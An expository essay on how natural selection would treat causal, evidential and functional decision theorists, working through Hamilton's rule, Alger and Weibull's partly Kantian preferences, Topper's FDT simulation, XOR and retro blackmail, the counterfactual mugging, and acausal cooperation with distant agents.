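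Defecting yields 3 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so cooperation is a strictly dominated strategy. Skyrms showed that selection can favour such a strategy if partners' strategies are correlated. If the correlation is perfect, selection must favour the strategy that does best against itself.

Biologists know a version of this result as Hamilton's rule. William Hamilton argued in 1964 that helping relatives can spread if the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms 2002) derives the rule from the formula above. Relatedness becomes *R* = P(cooperator | cooperator) − P(cooperator | defector), which is how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to have a cooperative partner. In the example, *R* equals *r*, and a cooperator loses 3 to give its partner 6, so the rule requires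 6*r* > 3.

Kinship is only one source of correlation. Offspring that settle near their parents will have neighbours like themselves, which biologists call population viscosity. Skyrms also lists detecting or signalling one's type, reciprocal altruism, and situations that depend on how the players behave. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, recognise each other, or have a gene that makes them prefer the same habitats. That is true for selection, but different sources of correlation imply different things about how an agent reasons.

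### Preferences that evolve among similar partners

Skyrms's formula applies to strategies. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would evolve if agents choose their own strategies. In their model, agents do what their utility functions recommend, but only material payoffs determine how fast each type grows. The utility functions can be almost anything, including selfish, altruistic, or devoted to one particular act. The type that Alger and Weibull found to be stable is partly selfish and partly Kantian:

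*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

Here *x* is the agent's strategy and *y* is its partner's. The first term is the agent's actual payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while an agent with κ = 1 does what would be best if everyone did it, which resembles Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could will as universal law.

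The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, *r*. To see why, suppose that a few newcomers play *y* in a population where everyone else plays *x*. The newcomers meet each other a fraction *r* of the time, so on average they earn:

(1 − *r*) × π(*y*, *x*) + *r* × π(*y*, *y*)

A partly Kantian agent with κ = *r* would assign this value to playing *y* against *x*. If the existing population consists of such agents, they already play the highest-scoring strategy, so newcomers who play a different one earn less.

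In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, switching from defection to cooperation changes the partly Kantian agent's utility by 6κ − 3, so the agent cooperates if κ is above one half, the same threshold as before. With other payoffs, the shift from defection to cooperation can be gradual as κ rises. In Alger and Weibull's example, the payoffs are 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for a lone defector and 2 for a lone cooperator. Agents always defect if κ is at most a quarter, always cooperate if it is at least two thirds, and randomise between those values.

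Siblings have an assortment of one half, because if one sibling inherits a rare trait from a parent, the other has an even chance of inheriting it too. For half-siblings it is a quarter. Alger and Weibull also calculate a case without family ties. Suppose a business school's new teaching changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, on average, and that graduates form half of their business partnerships with classmates. A student with the new ethics then has a partner who shares it about 0.5 × 39/99 = 20% of the time. This is well below the level needed for cooperation in our example.

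The result assumes that agents know their own preferences and the make-up of the population, but not their partner's preferences, and that they can neither choose a partner nor leave one. If preferences were visible, selection could favour other preferences, because an agent's preferences would then affect how its partner treated it. The proof of stability also assumes that the partly Kantian type has a unique best reply to its own equilibrium behaviour. Selfish agents can survive if matching is random, or if no agent's payoff depends on what others do.

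Assortment may differ between kinds of interaction, so Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in a market.

### Causal reasoners can behave the same way

In the model, the partly Kantian agent treats its partner's strategy as fixed and chooses the best reply, as a CDT agent would. It resembles an acausal reasoner because it also considers π(*x*, *x*), the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice. But it cares about this payoff because of its preferences, and need not believe that its choice is evidence of anything. Alger and Weibull also show that, where best replies are unique, the same behaviour evolves if agents inherit fixed strategies and do no reasoning. So if we observe cooperation evolving under assortment, we cannot tell whether the cooperators are EDT agents, CDT agents with moral preferences, or agents that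 follow inherited strategies without reasoning.

Ordinary altruism can have the same effect, as with the CDT agent that cooperated because it cared about its copy. The weight it had to give the copy's payoff was also just over one half.

Alger and Weibull stress that altruism and Kantian morality can lead to different choices. In their example, a player gets 2 for choosing A against B, 1 for choosing B against A, and nothing if both players choose alike. Everyone in one country chooses A and gets nothing. A fully Kantian visitor tosses a coin to choose, because that would be best if everyone did it, and gets 0.5 on average. An altruistic or a selfish visitor would choose B, getting 1 and giving the local player 2.

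Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, deny that Kantian types beat altruists where the two behave differently. Alger and Weibull's definition requires a stable type to out-earn newcomers in every equilibrium, so any type meets this requirement automatically if a game has no equilibrium. Akdeniz and colleagues close this loophole by letting players randomise, and they consider two ways of extending Kantian preferences to randomised choices. With the first, the partly Kantian type sometimes behaves differently from altruists, but altruists can then invade. With the second, altruists cannot invade, but every equilibrium among the Kantian types is also an equilibrium among altruists. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* (2020) had already concluded that if a stable preference exists once players can randomise, it produces the same behaviour as altruism.

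Altruism is still not a perfect substitute, since altruists can have equilibria that Kantians avoid. In the earlier game, act X yields 10 if the partner also chooses X and 1 otherwise, while act Y always yields 2. Suppose everyone plays Y, and *r* is one half. An altruist who gives its partner's payoff half weight values X at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and Y at 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so it keeps playing Y. A few newcomers who play X would meet each other half the time and average 5.5, so they would spread. A CDT agent with half-Kantian preferences would switch to X, since it also values X at 5.5 and Y at 2. Selection in this game therefore favours a Kantian over an altruist, although both may follow CDT.

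Philosophers of biology have also compared Hamilton's accounting with CDT directly. There are two standard ways to calculate whether helping will spread. "Direct fitness" counts the offspring an agent actually has, including any resulting from others' help, as Skyrms's formula does. "Inclusive fitness" counts the agent's effects on its own offspring and on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. In our example, cooperating reduces the agent's own fitness by 3 and raises its partner's by 6, so its inclusive effect is −3 + 6*r*, which equals cooperators' direct fitness minus defectors'.

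*Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* (2019) argues that direct fitness and inclusive fitness are mathematically equivalent, but that inclusive fitness represents causes better. Direct fitness leaves it ambiguous whether an agent's trait causes the help it receives or merely accompanies it. Inclusive fitness separates the causes properly, and its structure is analogous to that of CDT. Skyrms agrees that the two methods give the same value. The resemblance between fitness and EDT's formula is therefore weak evidence that selection favours EDT agents, since the same calculation can be done in a form that resembles CDT.

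The causal version can go wrong, however, when the effects of the two players' acts don't simply add up. Okasha and Martens note in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that Hamilton's original work assumed they do, an assumption called additivity. Skyrms gives an example without additivity. Suppose that clones always play each other, and that they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Clones that always cooperate get 3 and clones that always defect get 2, so cooperation spreads. But if we add the partner's payoff to the agent's, as Hamilton once suggested, defecting against a cooperator scores 8 and cooperating with one scores 6, which wrongly suggests that defectors could invade a population of cooperators.

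Altruistic CDT agents who actually had those summed preferences could still do well. If they can randomise, they are in equilibrium when each cooperates two thirds of the time. They then average 3.33, more than clones that always cooperate get.

### Common descent and shared reasoning

Two siblings may both cooperate because they inherited the same habit, but if one thought it over and defected, the other would still cooperate. In contrast, when two copies of a program receive the same inputs, one cannot choose differently unless the other does too. Both pairs could have the same *r* in Skyrms's formula.

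| Why partners are alike | What the partner does if the agent chooses differently |
|---|---|
| They inherited the same habit | Acts as before |
| They deal with each other repeatedly | May respond in later rounds |
| They can see signs of each other's type | Responds if the signs change |
| They run the same program on the same inputs | Chooses differently too |

The second and third cases involve ordinary causation, which a CDT agent takes into account. The last case is the only one in which the partner's choice depends on the agent's reasoning in the way FDT describes.

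Acausal reasoners may fail to cooperate even where selection favours cooperation. A selfish FDT agent whose sibling cooperates from habit will defect, since the habit does not depend on the agent's decision function. A selfish EDT agent might cooperate if it is unsure whether it inherited the habit, because cooperating would be evidence that both siblings inherited it. If it already knows, the tickle defence applies and it defects. With *r* above one half, selection would favour relatives who cooperate from habit over these reasoners.

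Suppose that agents inherit the decision theory itself, and that half of a population consists of FDT agents with identical decision procedures and the other half of CDT agents. Nobody can tell which type a partner is, and *r* is 0.2, so an FDT agent meets its own type in 60% of its games. If it cooperates, so do the other FDT agents, and its expected payoff is 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 4, so it cooperates. But the CDT agents meet cooperators in 40% of their games and average 4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4, so they multiply faster.

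The FDT agents' share falls until they make up about 37.5% of the population. Below that level, they meet their own type less than half the time, so they start to defect, and both types get a payoff of 4. Their share fell to this level even though they maximised expected utility by FDT's standard throughout. An FDT agent compares cooperating with what would happen if its whole type defected, whereas selection depends on how its payoff compares with its rivals'. If *r* were above one half, the FDT agents would always cooperate and would outgrow the CDT agents, but so would agents that cooperated out of habit.

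This example also assumes that all FDT agents use the same decision procedure, but DiGiovanni stresses that agents can share a theory without sharing a procedure. Even paying attention to different evidence about each other could break the link between two agents' choices. Suppose that 80% of an FDT agent's partners also follow FDT, but only 60% of those use procedures similar enough to its own to link their choices. The agent's choice is then linked to its partner's in only 48% of games. Cooperating always reduces the agent's payoff by 3 and adds 6 when the choices are linked, an average of 2.88 per game, so defecting is slightly better.

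DiGiovanni adds that agents who bargain with each other may have reason to weaken such links. An agent that expects the other side to give in gains by making its demand independently. Even highly capable agents may also have developed different bargaining methods because they learned against different opponents.

These points are strong reasons not to expect cooperation between strangers who merely endorse the same theory. They are weaker reasons to doubt cooperation within a lineage of near-copies, because those agents inherit their models and shortcuts along with their theory, so assortment and shared reasoning can occur together.

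In such a lineage, a decision theory could have an advantage over a habit if the agents often face new kinds of partner. An FDT agent that meets a copy made yesterday can work out that their choices are linked and cooperate immediately. A selfish CDT agent would defect, and selection might take many generations to give its descendants suitable preferences. But those preferences could be simple. According to Alger and Weibull, the stable degree of morality depends on how partners are matched, not on the payoffs, so one value of κ could serve for every game a lineage plays with its copies.

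## Selection when agents can predict or recognise each other

Even if partners meet at random, cooperators can mostly benefit one another if they recognise their own type and defect against everyone else. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population in which FDT agents do this. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against CDT agents and agents that always cooperate. Before each game, each player receives a 90% accurate signal of its partner's type. The population has 10,000 agents, with 100 pairings a generation, 1% turnover and 0.1% mutation.

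A CDT agent gains 3 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so it ignores the signal. An FDT agent reasons that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. In the first generation, it cooperates if the signal indicates an FDT partner and otherwise defects, even against partners that always cooperate.

| Type | Against FDT | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
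| FDT | 6.70 | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4.30 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 6.1 |
| Always cooperates | 1.30 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 3.1 |

The averages come from Topper. The other figures follow if the three types start out equally common and a mistaken signal is equally likely to indicate either wrong type. FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the other two types, because they occasionally mistake a partner for another FDT agent. But they earn 2.4 more than CDT agents against FDT partners, which more than makes up for this.

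### How accurate the signal must be

Topper found that FDT agents had no advantage when the signal was right 60% of the time, but came to dominate at about 65% and above. Accuracy matters because FDT agents cooperate only when they expect to gain from it. Cooperating takes 3 from an agent's payoff and adds 6 only if its partner is an FDT agent that has also received an FDT signal, so the probability of this must be above one half. With 90% accuracy and equal numbers of each type, an FDT signal is correct with probability 0.9, and the partner's signal is then also correct with probability 0.9, so the probability of gaining the 6 is 0.81.

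With 65% accuracy the probability is only 0.42, so FDT agents defect at first. But the agents that always cooperate soon die out, which makes an FDT signal more reliable because fewer agents of other types are left to trigger it by mistake. Once FDT and CDT agents each make up half of the population, the probability is 0.51, just enough for FDT agents to cooperate. With 60% accuracy it reaches only 0.45, so FDT agents keep defecting and earn the same as CDT agents.

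Topper also tried random payoffs. In general, if the agents that always cooperate have died out, the probability has to exceed (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*), where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff for cooperating alone. If *R* were 5 instead of 7, the threshold would rise from one half to three quarters. In an evenly split population of FDT and CDT agents, the signal would have to be right about 83% of the time.

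Another run began with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. Topper says that cooperation starts near parity, but this doesn't fit a 90% accurate signal. By the same calculation, FDT agents would cooperate once they made up about 6.5% of the population, so they would do so from the start of this run. With 65% accuracy, they would need to make up about 47%, which is near parity. In that case, FDT agents would defect at first and earn exactly what CDT agents earn, so selection wouldn't change their share. If mutants were equally likely to be of any type, mutation would slowly even out the numbers until FDT agents began to cooperate and pull ahead. Without mutation, they could reach that point only by chance.

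The paper considers two more games, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and a beauty contest. The first again favours FDT agents over CDT agents. In the usual beauty contest, each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Suppose that half of the players are FDT agents who all guess alike, and the others guess 50 on average. If the FDT agents guess 25, the overall average is 37.5, and two thirds of that is 25, so they are right. But a CDT agent that knew how the others would guess would also choose 25, since one player in a large group barely affects the average. The beauty contest therefore rewards accurate beliefs about other players, which CDT agents can have too.

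### What the simulation leaves out

CDT agents in the simulation cannot commit. If they could, a CDT agent that expected its partners to read its type would have a causal reason to become a visible conditional cooperator, much as a CDT designer has reason to submit a program that cooperates with programs like itself. Two such agents would each get 6.7 from the other, as two FDT agents do, and so would two agents that inherited the rule "cooperate on this signal" and never reasoned about it. The simulation does not include EDT agents, which would probably cooperate with their own type for much the same reason as FDT agents.

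Topper also assumes that FDT agents with the same signal make the same choice, which DiGiovanni would doubt. With 90% accuracy, an FDT agent in the first generation would still cooperate as long as the choices of more than about 62% of pairs were linked in this way. With 65% accuracy, a few unlinked pairs would be enough to stop cooperation.

The most important omission is that nobody can fake the signal. Consider a defector that gives off the same signal as an FDT agent. If FDT agents keep to their first-generation rule, they cooperate with it 90% of the time, and it earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. FDT agents earn only 6.7 against each other:

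0.81 × 7 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 6.7

In a population almost entirely of FDT agents, an impostor that fools its partners with probability *s* earns 4 + 6*s*, which is more than the FDT agents earn if *s* is above 45%.

FDT agents in the simulation, however, adjust their choices to how common each type is, which gives them some protection. Suppose only FDT agents and perfect impostors remain. FDT agents then can't use an FDT signal to tell which type a partner is, so they cooperate only while they make up more than about 56% of the population. Above that threshold, impostors earn 2.7 more per game than FDT agents, so selection pushes the population towards it. Below it, FDT agents defect and everyone gets 4. This stops the impostors from gaining any further, but it doesn't bring cooperation back.

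Even this protection requires FDT agents to know that the signal has been compromised. If they count impostors as CDT agents and still believe that CDT agents give off an FDT signal only 5% of the time, they keep cooperating until their share of the population falls to about 6.5%. At a 10% share, they average a payoff of 1.84 per game, although they could get 4 by defecting.

### Honest faces

David Gauthier defended conditional cooperation long before anyone had formulated FDT. His "straightforward maximisers" always take the act that serves them best. His "constrained maximisers" cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate, and pass up the extra gain from cheating them. According to Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Gauthier compares two arguments about agents whose dispositions everyone can see. In the first, other people's behaviour is held fixed, so straightforward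 maximisers do better because they can cheat a cooperator. Gauthier rejects this argument and endorses the second, in which people respond to the dispositions they see and so cooperate only with constrained maximisers. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, where the predictor plays the role that visible dispositions play here.

Gauthier's reasoning applies to selection when cheats are visible, because fewer people will cooperate with a lineage of them. But people are rarely transparent. Gauthier recognised this, and argued that when dispositions are only partly visible, constrained maximisers do better than cheats only if they recognise each other often enough to make up for the times that cheats exploit them.

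The economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions provide the necessary evidence. Someone who feels guilt or sympathy may pass up a chance to cheat, and involuntary signs such as blushing, which are harder to fake than a promise, help others identify such people. Soares's example of unreliable people whose faces give them away relies on the same mechanism. A person who cooperates out of guilt need not hold any view about non-causal dependence.

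Frank's account also allows for the effort of checking a partner's type. Suppose that honest agents can learn a partner's type for certain, but doing so lowers their payoff by 0.3. If the partner is a cheat, checking lets them defect and get 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3 before the 0.3 is subtracted. Checking therefore raises their average payoff if more than 10% of partners are cheats. When there are more cheats than that, honest agents check, and cheats become less common as long as at least a tenth of the population is honest. When there are fewer, honest agents stop checking and cheats become more common. The share of cheats therefore stays around 10%, or around 30% if checking lowers the payoff by 0.9. Honest agents and cheats coexist in Frank's own model for a similar reason.

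### Preferences that others can see

Norman (2004) notes in *Dynamically Stable Preferences* that Frank's work was a forerunner of what economists call indirect evolution. Alger and Weibull's model of evolving preferences is another example of indirect evolution, and it assumes that partners cannot see each other's preferences.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that if players can see each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the players a higher average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a population of defectors is therefore unstable. Newcomers who prefer to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else would get 4 against the defectors, as the defectors do, but 7 against each other. If preferences are hidden, the newcomers cannot recognise each other, and defection is stable.

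Between these extremes, the kind of signal matters as well as its accuracy. In the model from *Evolution of Preferences*, defection can become unstable even if players rarely see a partner's preferences, as long as they see them perfectly when they do. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates does worse) is stable, including mutual defection, however often players receive the signal.

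The payoffs used here make it easy to see why. Let *h* be the probability that a conditional cooperator cooperates with its own type, let *f* be the probability that it mistakenly cooperates with a defector, and let *p* be the conditional cooperators' share of the population. They earn more than defectors if:

*h* / *f* > 1 + 1/*p*

| Conditional cooperators' share | Ratio of *h* to *f* they need |
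|---|---|
| 1% | above 101 |
| 10% | above 11 |
| 50% | above 3 |
| 90% | above 2.1 |

Topper's signal at 90% accuracy gives a ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18, so conditional cooperators spread once they make up about 6% of the population. If a signal is never wrong, *f* is zero and they can spread from any starting number, even if players rarely receive the signal. If a signal is almost uninformative, the ratio is close to one and they never spread.

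*Robust Evolution Of Contingent Cooperation In Pure One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemmas. Part I* (Heiner, 2002) reaches a result that seems more optimistic. In Heiner's model, conditional cooperators will evolve from any starting population if they can detect their own type better than chance and if *P* − *S* is less than *T* − *P*, where *T* is what a lone defector gets. The game used here meets this payoff condition, since 3 is less than 6. But Heiner uses a curve from signal detection theory that plots correct detections against false alarms as the observer's standard of evidence changes. If signals vary in strength, rare cooperators can choose to cooperate only with partners who give the clearest signals, and so achieve a high ratio of correct detections to false alarms. Pardo's almost uninformative signals don't allow this.

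Heiner also found that cooperators cannot survive among a large majority of defectors if they use the information only to decide whom to play with or when to leave, and if finding another partner lowers their payoff at all. This holds even if they recognise other cooperators perfectly.

In Norman's own model, each player has an inherited bias towards one act and receives a noisy signal of both players' biases. If the signals are accurate enough, cooperation can be stable in some Prisoner's Dilemmas, roughly those in which a player loses less by cooperating when the other player also cooperates. For example, suppose a lone defector gets 8 instead of 10. A player then loses 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and 3 by cooperating with a defector. A player whose bias makes cooperating feel worth an extra 2.5 wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. With the earlier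 payoff of 10, a player loses 3 by cooperating in either case, so a bias makes the player want to cooperate with everyone or with no one.

All of these players can be CDT agents, so visible preferences are another way for CDT agents to get the gains that FDT agents get in Topper's simulation.

### Newcomb's problem as a contest between types

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, came much closer to modelling selection between decision theories. Their model randomly matches players from one population, the predictors, with players from another, the "predictees". A predictor foresees a predictee's choice by observing its type. All predictees maximise expected utility, but the two types calculate it differently. Predictees who use the "Backtracking Principle" account for their own predictability and take one box, while those who use the "Disconnection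 Principle" ignore it and take both. Given that predictees are predictable, evolution favours the backtrackers.

In Albert and Heiner's model, the inherited trait is a way of calculating expected utility, which is the kind of trait that must be selected if competition favours acausal theories. But a causal decision theorist can accept the result. Albert and Heiner show with an explicit causal analysis that it requires no unusual causal assumptions. A predictee's type exists before the prediction and influences both the prediction and the choice. The advantage also depends on the predictor's ability to observe types, as the FDT agents' advantage does in Topper's simulation.

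The model has only two types, so it leaves out a predictee that looks like a backtracker and then takes both boxes. How well such an impostor would do depends on what honest agents give up. Say that others recognise an honest agent with probability *a*, that recognition is worth *b*, and that behaving honestly costs *c* on average. An impostor who avoids this cost, and passes for honest with probability *s*, does better if:

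*s* > *a* − *c*/*b*

In a population of FDT agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 6 and *c* is 2.7, which gives the 45% found above. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, recognition is worth $1,000,000 and honesty costs $1,000, so an impostor would have to fool the predictor more than 98.9% of the time. One-boxers are therefore much harder for impostors to outcompete than cooperators are. But if the transparent box held $500,000, an impostor who fooled the predictor half the time would earn more than the one-boxers.

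## Where acausal reasoning costs an agent resources

Some predictors leave money for agents they expect to behave well, but others could take money from agents they expect to give in. In **XOR blackmail**, a homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. It sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both (the logical relation called XOR). The letter explains all of this. Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem under the name "evidential blackmail", with a scandal instead of termites.

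An EDT agent holding the letter reasons that if it pays, the house must be free of termites and it is out $1,000. If it refuses, the house must have termites and it is out $1,000,000. So it pays, although no termite has ever left a house because of a cheque. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never errs:

| | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive a letter | 99% | 1% |
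| Average termite damage | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Average payment | $990 | $0 |
| Average total loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Paying costs an average of $990 per homeowner and prevents nothing. It looks wise only if we leave out the homeowners who got no letter, because among those who got one, payers lost $1,000 each and refusers lost $1,000,000 each. Leaving the others out is the same mistake as counting cases of torture per red light.

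The other acausal theories avoid this loss, as does CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) explains how an FDT agent thinks about the letter. If its decision function returned "pay", that might change whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites. The agent would be $1,000 poorer for paying either way, so it refuses. A UDT agent compares the entries in the bottom row of the table and also refuses. A CDT agent refuses because paying won't affect the termites.

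The tickle defence doesn't help here, because however well an EDT agent knows its own desires, anyone who gets the letter and pays still has a sound house. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent would avoid paying only if it were already certain of refusing, because it could then no longer imagine paying. It could also commit to refusing before any letter came, when this would be worth up to $990 to it. DiGiovanni points to this kind of commitment in reply to the claim that UDT outcompetes an EDT that updates on what it sees.

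The weakness matters more when more letters arrive. Yudkowsky's entry *termite dilemma* points out that the predictor can seek out EDT agents whose buildings have no termites and collect from each of them. Agents who refuse to pay get a letter only if they do have termites, so for them it is a free warning.

An EDT agent that one-boxes in a single Newcomb problem gains enough over a CDT agent to pay for 979 such letters. But if predictors also have to compete for resources, we should expect letter writers to become common and predictors like Newcomb's to stay rare, because letter writers earn money while Newcomb's predictor gives it away.

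EDT agents will also pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent that knows the contents usually ends up without the million, as in the transparent version of the problem, while one that doesn't know takes only the opaque box and probably finds the million in it. With a 99% accurate predictor, not knowing is worth $979,000 to the agent, and whoever controls the information could charge nearly that much. An FDT agent that chooses among policies would leave the $1,000 behind even if it could see the million, so it has no reason to pay.

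### Threats that depend on a forecast

Ordinary blackmail favours FDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, a program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She therefore starts it against CDT and EDT agents, who pay once it is running, but not against an FDT agent, who would refuse.

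Refusing is riskier if she sometimes errs. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay in 0.09% of cases, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an FDT agent that maximises expected money refuses, even after receiving the threat. But selection may not favour refusing, for the same reason that the all-in bettor was ruined. If each agent has $1,100,000 and keeps its own fortune, always refusing lowers its growth rate by about 0.22% per encounter, while always paying lowers it by about 0.09%. The refuser is nearly always better off, but about once in 1,100 encounters it loses ten elevenths of its fortune. An FDT agent with logarithmic utility would pay, so the problem here is the utility function rather than the decision theory.

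CDT agents that rewrite themselves are still vulnerable to one kind of threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", a researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and threatens to cause a market crash that would cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The agent may rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to attack. A CDT agent thinks the rewrite can't affect a forecast based on its old code. If it is sure the attack is coming, it prefers to keep the option of paying, and would even give up $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. The researcher can predict this from the old code, and so attacks.

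In each of these cases, an FDT agent refuses because refusing makes the threat less likely. If a blackmailer threatens everyone without predicting how they will respond, refusing doesn't make the threat less likely, so an FDT agent would pay the $1,000, as a CDT agent would.

### Payment for gains that never arrive

FDT and UDT have their own weakness in the counterfactual mugging. Agents that follow them pay Omega $100 when a coin lands tails because they would have received $10,000 if it had landed heads. Whether this leaves them poorer depends on whether the coin ever lands heads.

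An agent that pays gains an average of $4,950 per meeting if it meets Omega repeatedly, with a new coin each time. One heads makes up for 100 tails, so over ten meetings a payer ends up behind a refuser only if all ten coins land tails, which has a probability of about 0.1%. A payer that meets Omega only once, after the coin has landed tails, loses $100. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes this single meeting. It adds that the coin lands tails in nearly all of the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in, so few copies of the agent in those worlds would gain from its paying.

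The argument between DiGiovanni and the commenter interstice depends on whether the agent can commit to paying before the coin lands. DiGiovanni expected selection to work against agents who pay in a one-shot mugging, and interstice answered that even a CDT agent would commit to paying in one. DiGiovanni replied that "one-shot" was meant to rule out any chance to commit, because the agent first faces Omega after the coin has landed.

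We can put both cases in one formula. Let *q* be the share of a lineage's encounters with Omega in which the coin lands heads and Omega really pays. Per encounter, payers average:

*q* × $10,000 − (1 − *q*) × $100

This is positive if *q* is more than 1/101, or about 1%. With fair coins *q* is one half, so interstice is right that where muggings recur, agents who refuse fall far behind agents who pay. A CDT agent that foresees this will adopt a policy of paying. DiGiovanni is right that if *q* is zero, paying is a pure loss, even if the policy looked good from an imagined standpoint before the toss, because no ancestor received $10,000 that could support descendants. interstice came close to this point by suggesting that DiGiovanni would do better to argue that situations which select for LDT won't arise.

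However, the inherited trait usually covers both cases. A lineage that evolved to pay in recurring muggings will probably also pay in the occasional hopeless one. Its gains from one ordinary mugging cover the losses from 49 hopeless ones, so selection would remove the trait only if hopeless muggings were at least 50 times as common.

Frauds could be that common, because anyone can claim to be Omega and announce that the coin has just landed tails. A payer that can't tell frauds from real Omegas can lose money overall even if real ones exist. A comment beneath *Counterfactual Mugging* describes another being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a fraction *p* of encounters are with No-mega and the rest are with Omega, payers average (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusers average *p* × $10,000. Payers do better only if *p* is below about a third. The argument for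 paying therefore depends on a premise about which beings an agent is likely to meet. Nobody has met either one, so the calculation doesn't tell us which disposition to expect.

*Evolution and Ambiguity* (2021) models a large population of different genotypes and concludes that evolved preferences will be dynamically consistent, meaning that an individual carries out the plan that looked best at the outset. These preferences may violate what economists call consequentialism, the principle that one should ignore outcomes that can no longer happen. An agent that pays Omega violates this principle in the same way, so the result favours such agents. But the paper is about attitudes to risk and unknown probabilities, and its model doesn't include an Omega that rewards agents for their dispositions.

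In Rtischev's (2012) model, agents may be transparent or opaque, and some have "mindsight", the ability to observe how a transparent partner makes decisions. Transparent agents evolve to be "rule-rational", following the rule that serves them best overall, while opaque agents evolve to be "act-rational", taking the best act each time. This is close to DiGiovanni's view that competition rewards an agent for its disposition only when others can observe it.

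*Embedded Agency* describes a version of the mugging without Omega. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows her habits perfectly, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she always hides the card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents. When her card is low, she can save the 25 cents by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar on each high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents a deal, twice what she would lose by never showing a card.

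A UDT agent keeps the low card hidden and takes the loss, as it does with Omega. Here the good branch also occurs, because Alice will draw plenty of high cards over many deals. A CDT agent would show a low card in a single deal, but it would hide the card to protect its reputation if it expected to play Bob many times and Bob learned its habits by watching it play. Secrets of this kind seem much more common in real life than encounters with Omega, and most people who keep them must deal with the same acquaintances again.

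### Cooperating with agents out of reach

Some acausal reasoners would give up resources for agents they can never meet. The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do but are too far away to send us even a signal. An EDT agent may take its own generosity as evidence that those agents are generous too. If it loves forests and they love music, it may spend part of its wealth on music, expecting that they will spend part of theirs on forests. A CDT agent sees no such link and spends everything on its own aims.

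Giving away resources for acausal reasons leaves an agent poorer than local rivals that reinvest theirs, whether or not the reasons are sound as ethics or decision theory. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one gives away 1% of its wealth each period while the other reinvests everything. After 100 periods, the giver has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its rival's wealth. This ratio doesn't depend on the return, which multiplies both fortunes equally.

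| Share given up each period | Wealth relative to rival after 100 periods | After 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |

A forest lover could reply that this leaves out the forests the other side provides in return. Suppose that music takes few resources to provide here and forests take few there, so that each side gives up 1% of its wealth and receives what it would have had to spend 3% to get. Then the exchange serves the forest lover's values better overall.

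That may be an excellent reason to cooperate, but it changes the unit of selection. The reply concerns the total amount of forest anywhere, while selection depends on which agents outcompete others for the same resources. The distant forests give the forest lover here no successors, and the people who planted them pass on a love of music.

The distant agents might instead use their wealth to create new forest lovers with the first lineage's values and way of deciding. We could then say that the type has spread, if we add up regions that never compete with each other. But the newcomers and their sponsors would also give away 1% a period. In both regions the cooperators would shrink relative to neighbours who gave nothing, and the support would shrink with them.

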